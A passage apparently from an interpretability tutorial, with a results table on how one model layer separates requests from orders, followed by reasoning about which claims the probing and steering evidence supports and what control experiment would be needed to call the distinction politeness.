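| the same without any sentence containing "please" | 54% untrained, 79% trained | Training added grouping that does not depend on that word. |
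| classifier on held-out sentences | 96% correct | The layer contains the distinction. |
| shifting orders towards requests | replies opening with a courtesy rise from 8% to 35%; a random shift gives 9% | Something that distinguishes the two groups affects the replies. |

The researcher could then write that training made this layer group requests and orders more strongly than their wording alone does, that the groups overlap heavily, and that the difference between them affects the model's replies. To call the difference politeness, the researcher would have to repeat the shift with sentences that differ in politeness but not in grammar, such as "Close the file, if you don't mind" and "Close the file right now".
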